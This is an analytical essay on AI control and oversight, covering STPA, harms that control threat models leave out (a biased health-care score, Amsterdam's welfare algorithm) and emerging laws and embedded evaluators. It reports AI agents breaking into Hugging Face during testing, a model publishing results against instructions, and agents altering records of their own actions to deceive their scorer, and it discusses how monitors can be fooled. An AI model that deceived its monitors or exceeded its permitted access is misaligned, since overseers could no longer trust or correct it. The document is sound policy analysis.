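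Their main practical lesson is that an organisation must agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive. They point to how large technology companies keep their websites running. Managers set an allowance for outages, and once a service has used it up, the company delays new features. Senior managers can usually overrule the delay, but doing so has consequences for them, including having to account for it afterwards. A developer could set a similar allowance for unexplained alarms during a training run, so that on-call staff would not have to argue for a pause each time.

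These lessons are plausible, but Kroll and colleagues chose their cases because they had ended badly. Many organisations rush, reward growth and dislike bad news without suffering a disaster, so the cases cannot show how much each habit adds to the risk. They also don't establish that any of these pressures influenced OpenAI's on-call staff in June.

Commercial pressure does not always prevent a pause. After another of OpenAI's internal models published test results against instructions, the company withdrew the model until it had better safeguards. Transformer notes that no law required the withdrawal, and an OpenAI employee said it had slowed the company's own work. But OpenAI does not appear to have told the public about the incident for at least ten weeks, and during that time it celebrated the same model's success in mathematics.

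### Is the method too slow, too vague or too trusting?

A developer might object that it releases models too quickly for this sort of analysis. Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA can begin with a rough diagram, before the details of a design are settled. They also say that, in comparisons with older methods, it cost much less and found everything those methods found and more. However, they are promoting their own method, and most of its industrial uses have been in traditional safety engineering.

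A better reply may be that the model changes more often than the people who can pause a test. A developer could analyse its lines of authority once and then check only later changes. It would still need a new check whenever it reorganised its teams or, as OpenAI did in August, rewrote its rules.

A more serious objection is that the results are hard to quantify. RobotCorp and the manager each have to show that a risk is below a stated limit, and STPA gives neither of them a figure to compare with that limit. It identifies what could go wrong in the worst case but leaves out how likely that is, because Leveson doubts that anyone can know the probabilities in such systems.

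She has reason to be sceptical. In an example from the handbook, a manufacturer calculated that its aircraft batteries would give off smoke or gas once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of them malfunctioned within two weeks. Still, a manager choosing between hiring reviewers and buying a better monitor needs to know which would reduce the risk more, and can't learn that from a list of possible mistakes.

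The two approaches can work together. The manager can use STPA to find that her claim depends on how fast somebody orders a pause, then measure that with unannounced drills. If on-call staff stopped the agent within half an hour in 18 drills out of 20, she would have a rough figure for a premise that her staff had only asserted. Other premises, such as whether executives would accept a delay that lost them a major customer, are harder to test with drills.

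Adding rules and checks can also create new dangers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complexity itself causes accidents, which implies that each extra safeguard may make matters worse. In an example from Leveson, NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. Every software problem came from the system that managed the duplication, and the simpler control software worked perfectly. Leveson's answer to Perrow is that extra controls can help if engineers derive them from a model of the whole system and keep checking them against that model. Kroll and colleagues accept this answer but warn that the more detailed the model is, the more easily people will mistake a completed analysis for a safe system.

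The most important objection for AI control is that Leveson developed her theory for accidents. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that the people who run a system are acting in good faith, and they reject discussions of AI as a disaster in itself, particularly when the AI is hypothetical. Control researchers can't assume the same good faith of the model. The security chapter of the *STPA Primer*, an early guide to the method, was unfinished.

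Leveson and Thomas now say that the same steps work for security. This is plausible because the steps cover the worst case, which an opponent will try to bring about. They also don't rely on obedience, so the analysis can include a model that disobeys on purpose.

But Leveson's whole scheme depends on feedback, and an adversary, unlike a faulty instrument, can choose to falsify that feedback when it will do most harm. According to METR and Redwood Research, whose findings Forlini reports, the agents in July made a large effort to alter the records of their own actions, mainly to deceive the software that scored their test. Analysts who use STPA on such agents must therefore ask whether the agent could have written or changed each report that passes up the ladder. They need security specialists and control researchers to answer that.

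The employees who receive those reports are rarely adversaries, and the older theory describes them well. On 27 June the security tool raised an alarm, and staff correctly traced it to the agents' messages. They then decided that the test could continue.

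## Which harms does the boundary leave out?

Control researchers design their protocols for harms that operators don't want, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, because their threat model is an AI model that works against its operators. But automated systems also do harm that their operators asked for, tolerated, or never noticed because it happened to somebody else, and a control protocol can work perfectly without stopping it.

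### How a threat model selects harms

The manager's safety case covers sabotage by the coding agent that causes serious damage, which her staff defined as any injury or a loss of more than $1 million. Suppose the agent writes billing software that overcharges 50,000 customers by $3 a month. In a year the customers lose $1.8 million in total, but none loses more than $36, and the company's revenue rises.

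If an executive asked for the extra charge, the agent hasn't sabotaged anything. If nobody asked for it but managers notice and let it stand, they are tolerating a harm that makes them money. Even if the agent added the charge on purpose to make its own results look good, the staff would have to decide whether 50,000 small losses amount to one large one. They would also have to decide whether customers' losses count at all, because the safety case doesn't specify whose losses the $1 million refers to.

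The severity threshold alone excludes many harms. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so outside reviewers had to supply a definition, and they set the financial threshold at $1 billion. That is reasonable for someone worried about catastrophe, but almost everything that goes wrong in an ordinary office falls below it.

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many of the most consequential failures look like normal work. These failures build up over months and involve several pieces of software and several departments, so no single output looks alarming. They also make the people and procedures that would have caught them less effective. Researchers have measured at least one such failure in detail.

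### A score that did what its makers specified

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial risk score that large American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The study used the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

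Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The health systems wanted to find the people with the greatest medical needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a doctor, discrimination and distrust of the health system. An accurate forecast of costs therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation that removed the gap in health, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

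Predicting cost was a normal choice. The programme was partly meant to save money, and an industry comparison judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but didn't see that choosing to predict cost had hidden it.

Now suppose the hospital had treated this software as an untrusted model and surrounded it with checks.

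| Check | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the software use race? | No, its makers left race out |
| Does it predict what its makers specified? | Yes, it predicts the next year's costs |
| Does the same score mean the same cost for both groups? | Roughly: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995 |
| Has it departed from its design? | No |
| Do doctors consider the patients below the automatic cut-off? | Yes, down to the 55th percentile |

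Healthier White patients get help that sicker Black patients needed more, and no alarm goes off. Each patient's score looks reasonable on its own. An analyst could see the harm only by comparing the two groups, using a measure of illness that none of these checks includes. The harm wouldn't lower the monitors' detection rate either, because a miss affects that rate only if somebody has counted it as a miss. The harm would also count as zero in the rule that compares how bad a miss is with how bad a false alarm is.

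The doctors did little to change the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the patients in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised it to 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors were not solely responsible for the result.

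If the software had ranked patients by illness and a hostile model had secretly marked Black patients down by the same amount, control researchers would call that sabotage. A good protocol would catch it and restore the original ranking. In the real case, the operator specified the biased ranking, so the same protocol would protect it and flag a model that secretly corrected the bias.

The remedy was fairly simple and didn't require closer monitoring of the software, but someone had to ask whether it was predicting the right thing. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model to predict costs and another to predict chronic conditions. Among patients in the top 3% of scores, 14.1% were Black under the first model and 26.7% under the second. The second was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. Chicago Booth's *How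 Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

### Privacy, fraud and power

Operators may also want something that invades other people's privacy. In 2017 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office ruled that a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, had broken data protection law when it gave Google DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The two organisations were testing an app that alerts doctors to kidney injuries, partly to show that it was safe, and the trust had not told patients enough about how it would use their records. Because both organisations wanted the transfer, a monitor looking for software that disobeyed them would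 have had nothing to report.

An authorised user can commit fraud with a model that never misbehaves. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the jobs they got at large American technology companies. Their wages helped fund the North Korean government, which is under international sanctions. A code reviewer looking for planted flaws could have approved all their work, because the fraud concerned who the employees were and where their pay went.

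Developers face a more dangerous version of the same problem. Their researchers often test models with the usual refusals removed, and Transformer describes the worry that a malicious employee could use such a model for a large cyber-attack. The same employee might tell a well-behaved model to give the company's most valuable files to a foreign government. In each case the model would be obeying an authorised person. A protocol could still stop these actions if its designers had forbidden them to everyone, but the designers would first have to include employees in the threat model.

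People who direct an AI system can also gain power over everyone else, and control may add to that power by making the system more obedient. A leader who wants to do something unjust usually needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI agents do the work and never disobey, the leader needs fewer people.

Governments have already used much simpler software to extend what officials can do. The Dutch national government used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the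 scandal in 2021. The algorithm served the officials who used it. People subject to such systems generally have few ways to challenge or even understand what has happened to them, so giving those officials better control over the software would not have protected the parents.

### When oversight does the harm

Monitoring itself harms some people, so adding more of it can do harm as well as good. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that many safeguards improve one part of a system while weakening another, and the people a safeguard burdens may not be the ones it protects.

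To investigate an alarm, a company needs records of what the agent did. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend an auditable record of every action, including the evidence the agent used and the rule that allowed it to act. But a full record of a coding agent's work is also a record of the engineer who directed it. It shows when she started work, what she didn't know and which of her mistakes the agent corrected. Testing the reviewers also means monitoring them, because the company has to record how long each one spends on a case and which planted flaws she misses. After the crash in Tempe, Uber installed cameras that raised an alert when an operator looked away from the road. Such monitoring is much harder to justify at a desk than in a moving car, particularly if managers also use the recordings to decide whom to promote.

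Stored records can also serve purposes that nobody had in mind when the company collected them. In May 2025, an American court hearing a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones deleted by users who had no part in the lawsuit. The order lasted until September.

Deleting records sooner would protect people's privacy but make some investigations impossible. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach until nearly two months after staff first noticed the agents' messages. A company that erased its logs after 30 days could not have traced how the trouble began. A company could keep its agents' logs for longer than its customers' conversations, and require a second person's approval before anyone opens a record that identifies an employee. These rules take little effort, but a company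 that thinks only about hostile models has no reason to write them.

Reviewing can also harm the reviewers. People who check for misuse may have to look at child abuse, torture and suicide, whereas checking code for sabotage is tiring but does no lasting harm. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had paid a contractor, Sama, whose workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of such things to train a safety filter. The filter spared ChatGPT's users some of what the workers had read. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and one told the magazine he had recurring visions of a passage he had read. Sama, which said counselling was available, ended the contract eight months early. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said similar work had damaged their mental health.

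Better filtering could make this job worse for the reviewers who remain. A stricter threshold leaves fewer false alarms for every real one. If the real alarms were images of abuse, a reviewer at the company with a million actions a day would go from seeing one about every 15 working days to one about every day and a half. A company could respond with shorter shifts, blurred images and proper medical care, but these would add to the cost of each check, and the earlier figure of $5 doesn't include them.

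### False alarms in Amsterdam

False alarms can also affect some people much more than others. Suppose the monitor checks a million harmless actions, 900,000 from one group of customers and 100,000 from another. If it flags 0.5% of the first group's actions and 5.5% of the second's, it raises 10,000 false alarms, an overall false-positive rate of 1%. A manager who sees only the overall rate would not learn that the monitor flags the second group's harmless actions at 11 times the rate of the first's.

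Amsterdam tried hard to avoid this. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, software to screen welfare applications and flag those that deserved investigation. An investigator could then ask the applicant for bank statements, summon her to a meeting or visit her home. The software screened people instead of an AI, but the city faced the same problem as a company with a monitor, because it had few investigators and each false alarm put an innocent person under investigation. The city also gave outsiders rare access. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how reporters examined the model and sent the city tests to run on applicants' data.

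The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. It gave each application a score and flagged those above 0.56. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

It also had to decide what would make the software fair. The results for the first version show how much depended on that choice:

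| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged (the false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The software treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and all other applicants worse by the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. As with COMPAS, no adjustment could have satisfied every measure.

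The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications to check whether the model was right, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before they bring in software. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

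The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to those whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and people without children, which the city hadn't checked for, grew.

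In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The aim was to flag fewer people than the caseworkers had, but the model flagged more and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be flagged wrongly, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city stopped the trial in November.

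The model probably raised too many alarms because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this with a higher threshold, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of that bias may have been due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, the 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 12. These figures are assumed, but they suggest that even 1,600 cases may be too few to tell whether a monitor treats two groups alike.

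The published accounts also differ on the trial's design. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application as well. If the first account is right, the comparison with caseworkers must rest on earlier records, which makes it weaker.

The people most likely to suffer from false alarms had objected from the beginning. The city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included people on welfare, and removed some variables, such as age, at its request. In March 2022 the Participation Council called for the project to stop, arguing that the software was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and it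 went ahead. Elected city councillors learned of the trial only in the month it was due to start.

After the Smart Check trial, Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, although the city's own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Stopping the software removed one source of unequal false alarms, but the older source, the caseworkers' bias, remained.

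### What a narrow claim is good for

Control researchers have a good reason to leave bias, privacy and working conditions out of their claims, because narrower claims are easier to test. If a company claims it would catch sabotage, testers can refute the claim by planting flaws that the company misses. A claim that the agent will harm no one in any way has no obvious test, and a company could answer any bad result by pointing to something else that had gone well.

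Amsterdam's trial supports this defence. The city had said in advance that it would judge the trial on whether the model was unbiased and whether it outperformed caseworkers, so officials had a reason to stop when the model failed on both. If they had promised only to make welfare better for everybody, the project manager's request for another 12 months would have been harder to refuse.

Other people and rules are supposed to deal with the harms the boundary leaves out. Europe has data protection law, many countries forbid discrimination, and a company's fraud investigators can do their job without AI control researchers. A team that understands sabotage may know little about kidney disease or welfare. The RobotCorp draft similarly leaves human malice and honest mistakes to separate safety cases. Even Kasneci and Kasneci, who want much wider analyses, say that research on misuse and catastrophic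 risk remains essential.

Another reason to keep the threat model of a hostile AI separate is that sabotage may be harder to detect than most of the harms in this section, which people found by comparing records or listening to complaints. A capable model that was hiding its sabotage might leave no such evidence, so some people need to look for sabotage and nothing else.

### How narrow scope does damage

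The defence depends on someone covering the harms that the claim leaves out. Before 2019, the makers of the health-care score could have said truthfully that it did not use race and that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. A hospital might reasonably have concluded that the score was fair. Researchers found the bias because they obtained data that outsiders seldom see, and no one inside the system had been responsible for looking for it. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. If so, a company that leaves discrimination out of its safety claim needs someone to keep measuring it after launch.

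A narrow claim misleads when a company shortens it. "We would probably catch this agent if it tried to sabotage our product" is a useful statement, but in an advertisement it may become "our AI is safe", which customers will take as a promise about their privacy and their bills. ISO/IEC's advice to avoid the word "safe" is especially relevant here. The company could instead publish a list of the harms it examined and the harms it did not, naming whoever is responsible for each. The list would also show any harm that nobody is responsible for.

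A narrow scope also does harm when the whole budget goes toward supporting the narrow claim. Amsterdam spent an estimated €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. The city spent the money on making a search for fraud less unfair, so it wasn't available to address other harms to the same people.

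A company that monitors AI agents has to make the same choice. With the strict threshold, its ten reviewers can check every alarm and find 6.6 harmful actions a day. If one reviewer instead compared how the agents treated different groups of customers, the other nine would miss about 0.6 more harmful actions a day. That is a real loss, but the tenth reviewer might find something like the health-care score, which affected patients for years without setting off an alarm. The company can't know which use of the reviewer's time is worth more until someone has checked for such harms.

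## Who outside the company can check the claim or enforce it?

An outsider who doubts the manager's claim about her coding agent can't settle the matter by testing the agent. He needs to know how much of the agent's work the monitor covers, how suspicious a change must look before it raises an alarm, and how many people review the alarms. Usually only the company has these figures. For any law or voluntary scheme, he can ask whether the company must disclose them, whether someone outside can check them, and whether anyone can order the company to change them. The answers depend partly on whether the law or scheme covers a model, a system in use or a company.

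### Models and systems in European law

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for models and for systems. Those for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic" risks. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but need not tell the public how much of the model's work it monitors. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those who sign it promise to give the people who manage risk appropriate resources, but the code doesn't specify an amount.

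Officials can learn more than the public can. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission may demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have little authority over a model that only the developer's own staff use.

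The Act's duties for *high-risk systems* are closer to the manager's claim, because they cover a system in use and the people who oversee it. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The Act lists purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits, so software like Amsterdam's Smart Check would count, but an agent that writes ordinary commercial software usually would not.

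Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although research reviewed by Parasuraman and Manzey suggests that telling people about the bias does not prevent it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must appoint overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 covers most of what Kasneci and Kasneci say a nominal overseer lacks, but it doesn't mention time.

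Article 26 also leaves the organisation free to arrange its own resources for oversight. If a city gave one well-trained official 10,000 alarms a day, a regulator could argue that this was not effective oversight, but could not cite a numerical requirement that the city had violated. The Act sets such a requirement only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

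For most of the listed uses, the maker assesses its own compliance. It must keep technical documentation, including an assessment of the oversight the system needs, and give customers figures for the system's accuracy. National authorities can demand the documentation, arrange tests, and order corrections or a withdrawal. None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Europe already regulates for safety.

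### Three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes it as the country's first law to regulate the developers of frontier models. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, which is the central concern of AI control.

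The law asks companies to describe their approach but doesn't ask for figures. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet both California's law and the European code. The section on mitigations lists "classifiers, automated detection, human review, and investigations", but doesn't give the share of activity they cover, the threshold for an alarm or the number of reviewers. OpenAI also describes a tier of risk in which a model can insert "subtle flaws or hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review". The manager's assumption that reviewers recognise 80% of flaws would be far too optimistic for such a model.

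OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions, called "defeaters" in safety cases, would undermine that reasoning. An outsider would probably learn more from that document than from the framework, but the passage doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing it.

California's law gives nobody outside the company a right to test its safeguards. A developer must explain how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require a minimum level of outside assessment. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, for example if a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a claim to monitor 95% of agents' actions is easier to disprove than a claim to use monitoring. Employees might supply the missing facts,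 since the law protects those who report serious dangers. The attorney general's office also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, rather than 15 days. Each repeat violation can bring a penalty of up to $3 million. New York has also created an office within its financial regulator to oversee large developers. The office can make regulations, so it might later require developers to report figures that the statute does not.

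Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. How much they add will depend on what the auditor has to decide. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own framework could approve a company whose framework promises almost no human review. An auditor needs a standard to decide whether the review is good enough, and there is no accepted one for monitoring coverage or staffing. The Frontier Model Forum draws a related distinction between confirmatory assessments, in which outsiders examine how well the developer carried out its own assessment, and robustness assessments, in which they apply independent methods.

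| Law | What it regulates | Must the company disclose the three figures? | Can an outsider test them? | Can anyone order a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A model on the European market | Not to the public, but the Commission can demand information | The Commission can evaluate the model | Yes, including a recall |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | A system in a listed use, and its maker and user | Not to the public, but authorities can demand documents | National authorities can arrange tests | Yes, including a withdrawal |
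| California | The developer | No, only a description of its approach | Not by right | Not directly, though the state can seek penalties |
| New York (from January 2027) | The developer | No, unless the new office requires it | Not by right | Not directly, though the state can seek penalties |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | The developer | Perhaps to the auditor | The auditor, as far as the audit extends | An audit finding is not itself an order |

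### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating AI developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. Such a law would apply to a company because of a characteristic such as enormous spending on AI research, not because one of its models passed a computing threshold. Those thresholds go out of date as developers get more ability from the same amount of training. Rules about uses burden the many businesses that apply AI, and can miss dangers that arise before a product exists. Much of the risk also depends on how a developer behaves, including how well it protects its models and what it lets them do internally.

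The Hugging Face breach supports this point, since it happened during a test and one of the models involved had not been released. But a small company might one day build something dangerous without spending enough to qualify. Regulators still have to decide what to require of the companies they choose. They could ask for a published policy, as California does, or send inspectors to check how many alarms went unread.

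The state laws and entity-based regulation would do little about the manager's company, because it buys its agent from a developer and doesn't train frontier models. Her agent probably isn't a high-risk system under European law either. The laws in the table therefore probably wouldn't require her to show her staffing figures to anyone, though a customer could demand them in a contract and a court might examine them after an accident.

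### Asking a judge to order better monitoring

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both legal grounds apply to businesses of all kinds.

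Bonta's suit would force OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also seeks any profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted every misled user.

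OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If the state wins, a judge could order changes that California's transparency law does not provide for. But the judge would have to decide how much monitoring is enough, and the state did not sue until four months after the attack.

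### What the White House accord asks for

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team make sure that the controls work and get any problems fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator will independently assess the controls. An independent board committee will receive reports from all these people and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

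Under the accord, monitoring and the people responsible for it need to be checked, which comes closer to checking the manager's claim than testing a model would. But the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company set its alarm threshold so high that the monitor missed half of all harmful actions, the monitor could still be operating as intended.

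The accord does not require any company to disclose its coverage, thresholds or staffing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing. The accord is voluntary for now, though the companies will meet to develop standards and the text says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law. The outside evaluator's stated task is only to assess, while the internal team and the board committee are responsible for getting problems fixed. Both are part of the company, even if the committee is independent of the managers.

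### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. *Embedded evaluators*, as the companies call them, can examine more than most earlier outside testers could. For GPT-5, OpenAI had arranged outside tests of the model's abilities, including carrying out cyber-attacks and planning laboratory work. An embedded evaluator might also follow a model's training, read the company's monitoring records and question its staff.

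OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and said they supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, and gave access to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in October.

| Evaluator | What it examines, and its access | Who pays | What it may publish |
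|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice. Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and some staff | Unclear | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, with records from that run | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Its findings, after redaction |
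| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Six weeks, with selected models and some staff | Unclear | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Unclear | Some of what it learns, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices. Six people, with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR | Its own conclusions, with narrow redactions that it can publicly dispute |
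| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards. The companies were still working out the details of access in September | Anthropic | Terms unsettled in September |

Apollo could learn a good deal about OpenAI's monitoring, since it can see the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. METR may test the monitors more broadly, but OpenAI has agreed to this only provisionally, and the two have not settled the scope. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Without that check, an evaluator would not know, for instance, whether anyone reads the alarms at weekends.

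Critics also doubt that the assessors' access is like an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

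Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI against rumour, but it seriously restricts what Apollo can report about how people work, since an employee's word may be the only evidence that, for example, reviewers are overloaded.

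METR's position at Anthropic is stronger. Its six people have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about the company's risks, incidents and practices, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR in the highest and others starting lower. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Of these evaluators, METR seems the best placed to count the alarms that nobody checked, but it can only report what it finds, and Anthropic would decide whether to hire more reviewers.

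### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Its alternative to full disclosure is to give deep access to a few evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions.

The argument for secrecy is reasonable for some of the figures an outsider would want. A company that published its exact alarm threshold would tell attackers how suspicious they can look without triggering an alarm. But the share of alarms that reviewers opened last year seems much less useful to an attacker, and the company could show even the threshold to an evaluator in confidence.

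The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that the companies also feared embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Employees may be less willing to raise concerns with an evaluator while a colleague is watching.

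A trade secret can also be evidence about risk. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR, along with customer data and legally privileged information. Architecture may affect how much of a model's reasoning a monitor can read, so an evaluator who can't see it might have to take the company's word for how much is readable. METR can at least dispute a redaction publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

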